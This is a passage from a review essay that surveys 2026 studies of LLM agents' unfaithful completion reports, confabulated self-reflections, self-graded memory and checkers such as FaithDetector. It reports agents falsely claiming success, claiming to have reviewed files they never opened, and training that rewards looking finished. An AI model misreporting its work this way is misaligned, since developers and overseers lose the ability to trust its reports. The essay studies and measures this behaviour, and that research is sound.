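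The four percentages describe claims that a developer noticed and an agent conceded. Developers probably notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong count, so the true mix could differ. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 reports against the records that came before them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

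Their definition of "unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the records but may be true, so 37.24% is not the share of reports containing a falsehood. The researchers also could not determine from the surviving records whether every claim was true, and may have missed some false ones. The figure is not comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, which counts only incomplete runs. Across all OverclaimBench runs, 54.6% produced misleading reports, on tasks designed to be demanding.

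After a developer challenged a claim, dealing with it took a median of three further messages from the developer and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took much longer, which raised the averages to 4.29 messages and 12.71 minutes. The miscounted to-do list also appeared in a file that recorded the state of the project, so the agent had to correct both the file and its message.

### How much a claim of success is worth

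A count of false reports does not tell a reader how far to trust the next one. That depends on how much more often the agent claims success when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)

The ratio is the share of successful runs in which the agent claims success, divided by the share of failed runs in which it does so. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the claim carries no information about whether a run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 runs out of 100, and claims success in 90% of its successes and 90% of its failures. It makes 54 true claims and 36 false ones, so 60% of its claims are true, which is the same as the success rate the reader already knew.

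When the ratio is not 1, the reader can update by working in odds, which compare the number of successes with the number of failures:

odds of success after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, collected the counts needed for this calculation. Their agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools and writing code, on 25 tasks such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug, with three attempts at each. To end an attempt, the agent submitted a short report and a yes-or-no statement of whether it had succeeded. A hidden program determined whether the attempt had succeeded, and the agent never saw the result.

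GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex program, succeeded in 55 of its 75 attempts. It claimed success in 54 of those 55 and in 3 of its 20 failures, so it was about 6.5 times as likely to claim success when it had succeeded as when it had failed (a likelihood ratio of 54/55 divided by 3/20). Before reading the claim, the odds of success are 55 to 20, a chance of 73%. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 18 to 1, a chance of 95%, which matches the share of success claims that were true (54 of 57).

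Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, succeeded in 34 attempts and failed in 41. It claimed success in 30 of the successes and 11 of the failures, so it was about 3.3 times as likely to claim success when it had succeeded as when it had failed. A claim of success from Opus raises the probability that the attempt succeeded from 45% to 73%, which is about Astra's overall success rate on these tasks. A learning loop that treated Opus's claims as verdicts would record 41 successes, and the agent would never reflect on the 11 that were actually failures.

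A report of failure is much stronger evidence than a claim of success. Astra reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts and in only one successful attempt, so a report of failure lowers the chance of success from 73% to 7%. For Opus in Claude Code, it lowers the chance from 45% to 8%. A designer with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking claims of success.

These ratios are rough. Astra failed only 20 times, so a standard 95% interval for its rate of false claims runs from 5% to 36%, which would put its ratio anywhere between about 3 and 19. The time and tool limits can also make an agent look more honest by ending attempts before it makes a claim. They ended 18 failed and three successful attempts by Opus in Claude Code this way. In the worst case, where Opus would have claimed success in all 21, its ratio would have been only 1.4, and a claim would have raised the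 chance of success from 45% to 53%.

### Failures that the agent had already seen

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also withheld the verdict from their agents, but the agents' success claims were much weaker evidence of success. The 30 robot tasks include finding the lighter of three coins with a balance and screwing in a light bulb. Claude Code, this time with Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%. The published rates imply that both agents claimed completion in nearly all their successful episodes, so the likelihood ratios are only about 1.2 and 1.4.

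| Agent | Test | Chance of success before claim | Claims after success | Claims after failure | Likelihood ratio | Chance after claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Lyu and colleagues | 73% | 98% | 15% | 6.5 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Lyu and colleagues | 45% | 88% | 27% | 3.3 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own program | Lyu and colleagues | 49% | 97% | 34% | 2.8 | 73% |
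| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Bai and colleagues | 72% | about 100% | 71% | 1.4 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Bai and colleagues | 70% | about 100% | 82% | 1.2 | 74% |

The same model in the same program has a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in one test and 1.4 in the other. A designer therefore cannot assume that a ratio measured on one kind of task, under one set of conditions, will hold for a new job. The tests differed in their tasks, their tools and the way agents ended an attempt, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered. It is safer to measure the ratio on the job itself. For the export agent, someone could compare 50 nightly files with the database and count how often the agent claimed success when the file was full and when it was empty.

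When robot agents falsely claimed success, the camera images they had already received were often enough to recognise the failure. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model only the final images from attempts at 23 of the tasks, and it recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same underlying model as the agent, without the history of the attempt. The agents made most of their false claims (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex) without looking at the scene again. In a test on a real robot, Claude Code ran a program that placed three dominoes, then wrongly declared the task complete without checking the spacing between them.

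The recognition rates alone don't measure how well the judge tells failure from success, because a judge that called every episode a failure would recognise all the false claims. The relevant measure is again a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the judge reports failure for failed episodes than for successful ones. Even if the rates are taken at face value, visible evidence leaves between a fifth and a third of the false claims unexplained, and some of those may have been honest mistakes.

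Bai and colleagues then added automatic checks after each grasp and placement. The share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16) when the agent received the results, and to 75.0% (15 of 20) when the system also retried failed actions. With so few failures, these differences are too small to show a benefit. Such checks may help little in any case, because a robot can grasp and release every block correctly and still build the wrong house.

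Agents can become more successful while their claims become less informative. In another comparison, Claude Code either sent the robot one action at a time or wrote programs that combined several actions with checks in between. The programs raised its success rate from 57.8% to 75.6%. False claims fell from 27 to 19, but failures fell faster, from 38 to 22, so the agent falsely claimed completion in a larger share of its failures. If it claimed completion after every success, as it nearly always did in the main test, 66% of its claims were true with single actions and 78% with programs, but the likelihood ratio fell from 1.4 to 1.2. The share of true claims rose only because the agent succeeded more often.

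Requiring the use of subagents in OverclaimBench had a similar effect. Fewer reviews were incomplete, but a larger share of the incomplete ones were misleading. Better tools may remove the failures an agent would have noticed and leave the ones it would have missed.

### Checking a report against the trajectory

A second model can check an agent's report against its trajectory before anyone relies on the report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and the preceding records, picks out each checkable claim, and looks for the four kinds of error the researchers had found in real sessions. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

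They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% for the baseline. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful, compared with 78.75% for the baseline. On macro-F1, which combines these two measures and averages them over faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42%. Most of the gain came from catching problems that the open question missed. In one report, for example, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling when the code used a "Load more" button.

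FaithDetector raised an alarm for about 87% of unfaithful claims and 2.2% of faithful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 39. The published rates imply that about 21% of claims were unfaithful. An alarm raised the chance that a claim was unfaithful to about 91%, and the absence of an alarm lowered it to about 3%. These figures are for single claims, so they cannot be compared directly with the ratios for whole robot tasks, but they show how much a reader can learn from the trajectory.

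Yang and colleagues used their own labels to judge which alarms were correct, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. Some disagreements were also about how much proof to require. One agent reported that installing some packages had created a certain file. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but FaithDetector raised an alarm because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards.

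A detector of this kind is also limited to what the trajectory contains. The export agent based its first report on the message "export completed", and that report could have passed the detector unless it had checked whether the message proved that the file contained any orders.

### Why agents claim work they have not done

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the attempts. If the grader relies on the final report, a confident account of unfinished work can score as high as finished work, and an honest account of what is missing may score lower. Training could have the same effect even if the grader were never wrong. On easy training tasks, an agent that reports finishing nearly always has finished, so the rewards do not distinguish doing the work from claiming to have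 done it. On a long review, doing the work takes much more effort than making the claim.

Yang and colleagues did not test whether this pressure causes overclaiming, and their evidence for it is indirect. They report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. They also cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would return, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training against a judge therefore produced false assurances in at least one system, but this does not show that it produced the overclaims in OverclaimBench.

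A direct test of whether the grader causes overclaiming would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy's grader would see only the final report, while the other's would check the report against the trajectory. If the grader is the cause, the first copy should overclaim more. Training that rewards honest admissions is a less direct test, since it could reduce overclaiming whatever its cause.

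Misreading is another possible cause. In the proof task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with a faulty step. When the model approved the proof, it restated the step in its correct form, as though it had recalled the familiar argument instead of checking the version it was given. It also stated that every step had a justification, though the faulty one had none. The researchers offer this explanation as an interpretation, not an established mechanism.

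The fresh judge in Bai and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether the agent misread the images. With a fresh context, GPT-6 Astra recognised most of the failures. Unless it also often mistook successes for failures, simple inability to read the images cannot explain most of Codex's false claims. The judge did have an easier job, because it only had to assess the result, while the agent had a long history of its own plans and actions in its context. That history may have led the agent to see what it expected.

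Misreading is a poor explanation for an agent's claim to have read 240 proofs after opening only one. An agent might conceivably confuse listing or searching files with reading them, but it might also claim completion out of habit, because reports of finished work usually end with such a claim. A habit would explain why agents in RUIBench claimed completion at similar rates after success and failure, often without looking again. But it cannot be a fixed habit, because Astra admitted 14 of its 20 failures to Lyu and colleagues, and agents disclosed the gap in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

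To test for a habit, researchers could keep the task and the model the same and change only how the agent has to finish. One group of agents would write a free summary, and another would have to list the files they had not opened and then give a verdict. None of the four studies varied this alone, but they do rule out some simpler explanations. The prompts in OverclaimBench did not push agents to conceal anything, and the proprietary models could fit all the files in their context windows. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were also no more likely than weaker ones to disclose an incomplete review, so greater capability alone does not seem to fix the problem.

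## How wrong diagnoses become stored lessons

While an overclaim misleads the person who reads the report, a false diagnosis can keep misleading the agent that stored it as a lesson. If the agent acts on the diagnosis and fails again, its next reflection may repeat the mistake.

Dixit and colleagues looked for such memory confabulation in logs from the public release of Reflexion. In these logs, an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo attempted 134 ALFWorld household tasks, with up to 15 trials each. In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection.

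### A mug task remembered as a tomato task

Judging whether a diagnosis is right usually requires someone who understands the task. Dixit and colleagues used a cruder rule that a program can apply to old logs. They counted a reflection as confabulated if it never named the object the task was about.

They also measured how often an agent repeated itself, using the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR). For a memory M that holds the reflections r₀, r₁, …, rₙ in order:

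RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1)

The numerator counts the reflections that are near-copies of any earlier one. The denominator counts every reflection except the first, which has no earlier one to match. The similarity score, sim, is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Two 100-character reflections are near-copies if at least 85 characters match in order.

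Suppose the export agent writes five reflections. The first gives an overloaded server as the cause, and the second repeats it almost word for word. The third gives a full disk as the cause. The fourth reuses the wording of the first, and the fifth repeats the third. Three of the four later reflections are near-copies of earlier ones, so the RRR is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen if its RRR is 0.5 or more.

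By this measure, 16 of the 50 memories were frozen, and none of the 121 reflections in them named the correct object. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment restated the task at the start of every trial. Agents with frozen memories needed an average of 7.6 trials, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.808.

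Part of that correlation is built into the measure. A run that ends after one reflection can't count as frozen because it has no later reflections to compare. In a long run, each new reflection has more earlier ones to resemble. RRR also measures repetition rather than error, so an agent that stored the same correct lesson five times would score 1. If the export agent changed "day-month" to "month-day" in an otherwise identical reflection, it would fix its mistake but still add a near-copy.

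### Feedback that does not point to a step

Dixit and colleagues blame such misdiagnoses on feedback that is only a pass or a fail. They compared four kinds of task from the same release:

| Task | Feedback after a failure | Frozen memories |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) |
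| HumanEval (short programs) | The unit test that failed | 4 of 23 (17%) |

In WebShop, 56% of the reflections in frozen memories described the failure, such as clicking the wrong item, but did not identify which size, colour or price requirement the agent had missed. Unit tests did not always stop an agent from repeating the same reflection. On one HumanEval problem, the agent wrote nine times that its program failed to update two bounds, and never worked out which input made the program loop forever.

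The comparison only weakly supports the explanation. The tasks differ in length, difficulty and subject as well as in feedback. The HotpotQA figure counts questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, not repeated reflections. The HumanEval figure is based on 23 problems, and a standard 95% interval for it, about 7% to 37%, includes the ALFWorld rate. A better test would run the same household tasks twice, once with the bare response "Nothing happens" and once with a reason attached.

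### Wiping the memory and parsing the log

A frozen memory may result from a hard task rather than cause the failure. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with up to 10 trials each, erasing the memory before every trial. The agent solved two of the tasks on its first trial, whereas the runs with memory had logged 7 and 8 trials on them. It failed the other 14, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the tasks. So at most two of the 16 cases show memory doing harm.

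They also tried replacing the agent's own diagnosis with failure signals parsed from the log. A short program picks out every action that produced "Nothing happens" and every action that the agent repeated exactly. The reflection prompt states the task and lists these failures. It instructs the model not to invent its own interpretation, to explain each failure in one sentence, and to write a new plan that names the exact objects and locations.

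With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the correct object. The average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. In the third, another task with a mug and a desk lamp, the agent had been following a search route that belonged to a different room. Once the prompt listed the action that had produced "Nothing happens", the agent looked for another lamp and solved the task in four trials.

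The rise from 0% to 86% is less impressive than it looks because the new prompt prints the task and asks for exact objects, so a model can name the mug by copying it from the prompt. Naming the right object also doesn't make a diagnosis right. The Reflexion agent that stood at the wrong desk and blamed the order of its actions was looking for the right mug throughout. When Dixit and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary reflection prompt, all 142 of its reflections named the correct object, but it solved only two of the 16 tasks. In one task, it wrote its numbered plan where the environment expected a command and got "Nothing happens" at every step.

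The method did worse on HumanEval. When Dixit and colleagues gave the agent the failing test and the type of error on the four problems with frozen memories, it solved two, the same number as before. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no reflections on them. On the two problems where it wrote reflections, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and from 0.50 to 1.00 on the other.

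### Whether the original runs succeeded

Dixit and colleagues contradict themselves on how the original ALFWorld runs ended. They report in their text and in the summary row of their results table that no tasks were solved within 10 trials. But the same table lists a number of trials to solve for each of the 16 tasks, from 2 to 14, and 12 of these numbers are below 10. The numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections, so they probably count failed trials. Reflexion stops reflecting once an attempt passes, so an agent that had 15 trials and wrote only two reflections almost certainly succeeded on the third trial.

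If so, the original agent solved at least 12 of the tasks within 10 trials with its memory in place, while the agent in the new runs solved two or three. Ten of the 14 tasks that Dixit and colleagues call too hard for the model are among those 12. Something else probably changed between the old logs and the new runs, perhaps the version of GPT-3.5-turbo. The two cases of harm rest on the same comparison, so they are weak evidence too. A sound test would run the agent with and without its memory during the same period, several times per task.

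The apparent successes also cast doubt on the figure of 0 of 121, since it would be odd for an agent to solve so many tasks while every one of its reflections described the wrong object. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the task's directory name. If the logs and directories were numbered differently, each set of reflections would consistently describe some other task, as the tomato reflections do. In three cases the reflections had the right destination, which counts against a mismatch, although a few could agree by chance. Dixit and colleagues do not report mention rates for the other 34 memories, which would help settle this because a mismatch would probably lower those rates too. Until someone checks whether the numbering matches, the tomato case can illustrate memory confabulation but cannot show how common it is.

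### Whether newer models diagnose better

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis directly, using 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task, including text adventures, science experiments and travel planning. Two AI models annotated the failures in each episode, and a human expert resolved their disagreements about the important failures.

The taxonomy has three classes of failure. A system failure is a malformed action, such as several commands run together. A strategy failure unfolds over many steps, such as when an agent walks back and forth between two rooms. An operation failure happens at a single step, such as when an agent repeats an action after an explicit warning. Each class contains more specific failure modes that depend on the task.

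The models had to detect whether an episode had room for improvement, locate the steps that went wrong, and diagnose the failure. GPT-4.1 answered the detection question correctly for 94% of episodes and Qwen3-32B for 95%, but every episode contained an annotated failure, so a model could do well by always answering yes. For the diagnosis, Huang and colleagues told the models which steps had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 then chose the correct failure mode in 56% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 45%.

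An agent reflecting on its own has to get all three stages right in turn. Huang and colleagues counted a location as correct only if the steps shared by the model's answer and the annotation made up at least 60% of all the steps covered by either. If the annotation marked steps 10 to 19 and the model answered 12 to 21, they would share 8 of 12 steps (67%), which is enough. Each model passed all three stages in fewer than 30% of episodes.

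Huang and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helped later. They gave agents a past failure to learn from, followed in some tests by unrelated episodes, and then placed them just before the point where a similar failure had occurred. For operation failures, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model had got all three answers right and in 37.3% of the rest. The published figures imply that the rate was about 21% when the model had found the right steps but misdiagnosed them, and about 40% when it had not found the right steps.

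A reflection that identifies the right step but explains it wrongly may therefore be worse than one that misses the step. The evidence is correlational, though, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid. The diagnoses treated as correct are uncertain too, because the two annotating models agreed only moderately on the failure mode before the expert stepped in. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

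A lesson can also fit one episode and mislead in the next. In a detective game, one agent stored the advice that the restaurant was a trap and to go west from outside the Chief's office. Another stored the advice to examine any object a character handed over and to read any document, which could also help in other games. When the lesson came from a different subtask of the text adventures, with no other episodes in between, all six self-improving methods scored between 17.6% and 23.0%, below the 23.9% scored by an agent with no memory of earlier episodes.

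These results show that models much more capable than GPT-3.5 can identify the task correctly and still misdiagnose why they failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both date from 2025, so the results do not establish how well the leading models of late 2026 diagnose failures.

### Whether agents follow their lessons

A false lesson does little harm if the agent ignores it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on their memories, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. They tampered with both raw experience (full trajectories of past successes) and condensed experience (lessons and summaries), then checked whether success rates changed.

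The researchers emptied the trajectories, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, inserted error markers into them, or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks about art and literature.

Tampering with trajectories often lowered performance sharply. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues shuffled the steps in the trajectories that a team of GPT-5.2 agents had collected, the team's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 75.4% to 47.0%. With a large Qwen3 model, unrelated trajectories cut success from 78.4% to 47.8%, but replacing the lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotpotQA with its memory intact and between 47% and 56% with altered lessons.

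The agents might have neglected the lessons only because they had trajectories to copy, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded less often on all four groups of web tasks when the lessons were removed, but it did about as well with garbled, irrelevant or meaningless text in their place as with the real lessons. The improvement from ReasoningBank is therefore weak evidence that its lessons are true, or even that the agent uses their content.

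Vague wording is one likely reason. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence in any layer, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. The models could often answer factual questions without any stored experience.

Agents do sometimes do worse because they follow a lesson. In one shopping task, the agent had to list chargers made by Anker, and its memory included advice on what to do when a search returned nothing. In the published log, the agent typed the search term without submitting it, then told the user that there were no Anker chargers in the results. Without the lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found several.

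These experiments don't show how agents respond to false lessons that are plausible. A sensible reader would also ignore a string of symbols, but might believe a well-written false claim that a server was overloaded. The comparison with trajectories is also uneven, because a trajectory shows the agent which commands the environment accepts as well as how to solve the task. This difference can't explain the harm from shuffling, though, because shuffling left the commands in place.

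Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) came closer to the missing test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of rules for the same situations, one correct and one plausible but wrong, and gave them to an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-Next. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, the agent succeeded in 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. The agent clearly used the content of the correct rules. With wrong rules it failed about one more task than with no rules, which could be chance. By contrast, in Nakayashiki's experiment a lesson from a single unlucky run changed some later choices, so the effect probably depends on how directly a lesson bears on the next decision.

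Reflection can also work well. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian had agents search for new materials in 30 chemical systems, over eight episodes each. Reflection added 4.6 new stable materials per episode for one Qwen model and 6.5 for a larger one, and the yield rose from episode to episode. The feedback was a continuous measurement instead of a pass or fail. This fits Dixit and colleagues' explanation, but Tan and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of feedback. Their agents sometimes disregarded their own reflections too, and reflection narrowed the search to fewer families of compounds.

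### How a stored error spreads

If agents copy trajectories more readily than they follow advice, a false diagnosis may do much of its damage through the actions it leaves in memory. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of copying in three agents: one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. Each agent stored past tasks with its outputs and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for the next task.

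Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, a pattern they call experience-following. This pattern alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers. They therefore ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved examples, but replaced its stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent immediately did better. When it stored every output, the gap between the two versions widened as it worked, because flawed paths led to more flawed paths.

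Agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that stored nothing new. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records, 13.0% when it added every attempt, and 38.9% when it added only attempts that matched the known answer. Under the same three conditions, the driving agent scored 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. The network agent's scores followed the same order, but with differences of only about three points. When a language model chose what to store, the driving agent scored 37.0%, below its score with the fixed memory.

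Deleting records helped only when the judgement behind the deletion was sound. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results on later tasks. When they judged those results against the known answers, the network agent improved from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the agent fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The memories held whole outputs instead of written lessons, so the experiments show how wrong actions spread, but not how wrong explanations do.

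Wang and colleagues describe a process that connects the two, which they call error reproduction. A false rule influences the agent's actions, the agent stores the resulting trajectory, and it derives the false rule again when it later reflects on that trajectory. Deleting the rule does not prevent this, because the trajectory remains. If someone deleted the export agent's advice to run after midnight, its memory would still hold a series of midnight runs marked "export completed", and the agent could easily derive the same advice from them.

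The evidence for the full cycle is still thin. Wang and colleagues flagged rules that were associated with lower success when an agent retrieved them, then examined new rules drawn from trajectories in which flagged rules had been retrieved. In most of the six settings, these new rules were more likely to meet the criterion for flagging. But a rule can meet that criterion because agents retrieve it on harder tasks, and hard tasks may produce several such rules in a row.

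Wang and colleagues also compared agents that stored their rules with agents that discarded them after each task. On ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 26.7% of tasks when it kept its rules and 54.7% when it discarded them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. Keeping rules did harm in these tests, but some of the rules may have been true in their original tasks and wrong only where the agent reused them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that many single lessons followed this pattern, helping on similar tasks and hurting on tasks near the limits of where they applied. Broad, loosely worded lessons did the most damage. Errors also built up when the agent stored one lesson after another, even though each had improved performance on the task it came from.

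How long a false lesson lasts also depends on whether it recommends an action or forbids one. Each time the export agent follows its lesson to run after midnight, it tests that lesson, and a check of the file would expose the mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a call to a program always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that call, so it never sees the call succeed. A false prohibition can survive even in an agent that checks every result, unless something makes the agent try the forbidden action again.

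## What happens when the agent judges itself

When the export agent moved its run to 1 a.m., it judged the change with a check it had written itself, and the check passed even though the file was empty. In many jobs nobody else judges the agent's work, because the right answer is unknown or a person would have to inspect every result. The agent then decides whether its own attempt succeeded, and that decision affects which attempts it reflects on, which it copies later and which changes it keeps.

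### Reviewing an answer without new information

In the simplest case, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and corrects any mistakes it finds. Early studies reported large gains from such self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without this help, accuracy on reasoning problems often fell after a review. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024), a survey of the research, found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback. There was little evidence that a prompted model could correct itself using only its own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

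A review can do harm because the model may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it then fixes four of its 20 wrong answers but spoils five of the 80 right ones, it ends with 79. A better model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones that it could spoil. An experimenter who stops the revisions as soon as the answer is right removes this risk. Reflexion had the same protection in question answering, because its Evaluator had access to the correct answers.

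A useful review therefore depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, and newer models still approve many of their own mistakes. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not judge the answers the same way for every model.

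These rates limit how much a reader can learn from a favourable self-grade. Even if GPT-5.4 approved all of its right answers, it would be only 2.4 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The corresponding limits are 3.2 for Haiku and 1.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. If GPT-5.4 got only a fifth of a set of hard questions right, at least 62% of the answers it approved would be wrong. The experiment tested grading on factual recall, so it does not show how much newer models gain from reviewing their work on other tasks, such as a long calculation.

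### Scores that become memories

A wrong grade does more damage if the agent stores it. Asadolahi and colleagues study agents that save each attempt with its grade and later use the well-graded ones as examples. If the agent retrieves high-scoring records first, a wrong answer with a good grade will come up more often. If it retrieves records only by their similarity to the new task, the good grade doesn't affect how often the wrong answer comes up, but it does make the agent give that answer more weight.

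They describe how such errors build up with two equations. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong:

e = e₀ + κp

share of newly approved records that are wrong = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The agent's error rate on new tasks, e, starts at e₀ with a clean memory and rises with the share of wrong records in memory, at a rate set by κ. The agent approves a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a right one with probability s. If e₀ is 40%, ℓ is 41% and s is 90%, then 23% of the records the agent approves when it starts with a clean memory are wrong. These records cause more errors, some of which the agent also approves. If κ is 0.38, the value Asadolahi and colleagues measured on a database task, the share of wrong records settles at about 34% and the error rate at 53%. With a large enough κ, the share would keep rising until every approved record was wrong.

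Self-graded memory improved accuracy despite the inflated grades. On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by writing database queries, an agent with self-graded memory got 54.0% right, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without memory. Asadolahi and colleagues then flagged suspicious records, using a signal that did not require the correct answers, and lowered those records' scores. About 90% of the flagged records were wrong, and accuracy rose to 56.9%. The false grades had therefore reduced the benefit of the agent's memory.

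An obvious remedy is to have another model regrade the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on Haiku's factual answers, using each new judge only to lower scores, never to change an answer. They then measured how well the stored scores correlated with the truth:

| Source of the new grades | Correlation of stored scores with the truth |
|---|---|
| None (Haiku's own grades) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.06 |
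| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 |
| Average vote of these three models | 0.27 |
| A verifier that looked up evidence | 0.81 |
| The correct answers | 0.97 |

Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that the other models share Haiku's blind spots, because their errors correlate with Haiku's (0.31 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.05 for the verifier that looked up evidence). Part of this correlation arises because each error is a grade minus the same true value, so even a judge that graded at random would show some positive correlation. The other models may also have lacked the facts rather than shared Haiku's blind spots. Either way, a second opinion added little unless it came with new evidence.

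In those tests, the agent graded whole answers. In *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents instead score every move in seven text-based games, including Tetris, Snake and Minesweeper. With each move, the agent states the reward it expects. The environment shows it the new position but not the actual reward, so the record of the game contains only the agent's own scores. Each agent plays 30 practice games under mostly lenient rules. After every three practice games, the researchers test it on three games with stricter rules, which it does not add to its memory.

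The agent can reread the scored records of its practice or summarise them as strategies to keep, mistakes to avoid and things to try next. The researchers can also train the model on the records, keeping the moves the agent scored highly as examples and dropping or correcting the rest.

None of these methods worked reliably. In a chess-like game that requires predicting exactly where many pieces will stand, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.017 with the raw records and 0.533 with summaries. In Plants vs. Zombies, a game of defending several lanes against attackers, it averaged 44.0 with the records and only 33.5 with summaries. Its summary contained sensible advice about gathering resources and covering threatened lanes but left out the timing and positions that the next move depended on.

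Training could do lasting harm. In Plants vs. Zombies, the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there at all 19 later checkpoints, although the model improved from 0 to as much as 30 in a game about when to cooperate and when to cheat. Shi and colleagues name unreliable self-scores and the mismatch between the practice and test rules as possible causes. A run trained on the true rewards would help separate the two.

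More accurate self-scores did not lead to more learning: across all the games, the accuracy of an agent's scores in one stretch of practice had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its improvement at the next test. But each test consisted of only three games, so the results were noisy enough that they could hide a moderate link. The agents also scored each move before seeing what it did, so some of their errors were failures of prediction. An agent that judged the move afterwards might do better.

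Nakayashiki also cites *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), in which Ye and colleagues found that evaluator errors produced spurious memories. The benefit of memory varied between repeated runs and with task order, so a single favourable run is weak evidence that an agent's self-judged memory works.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

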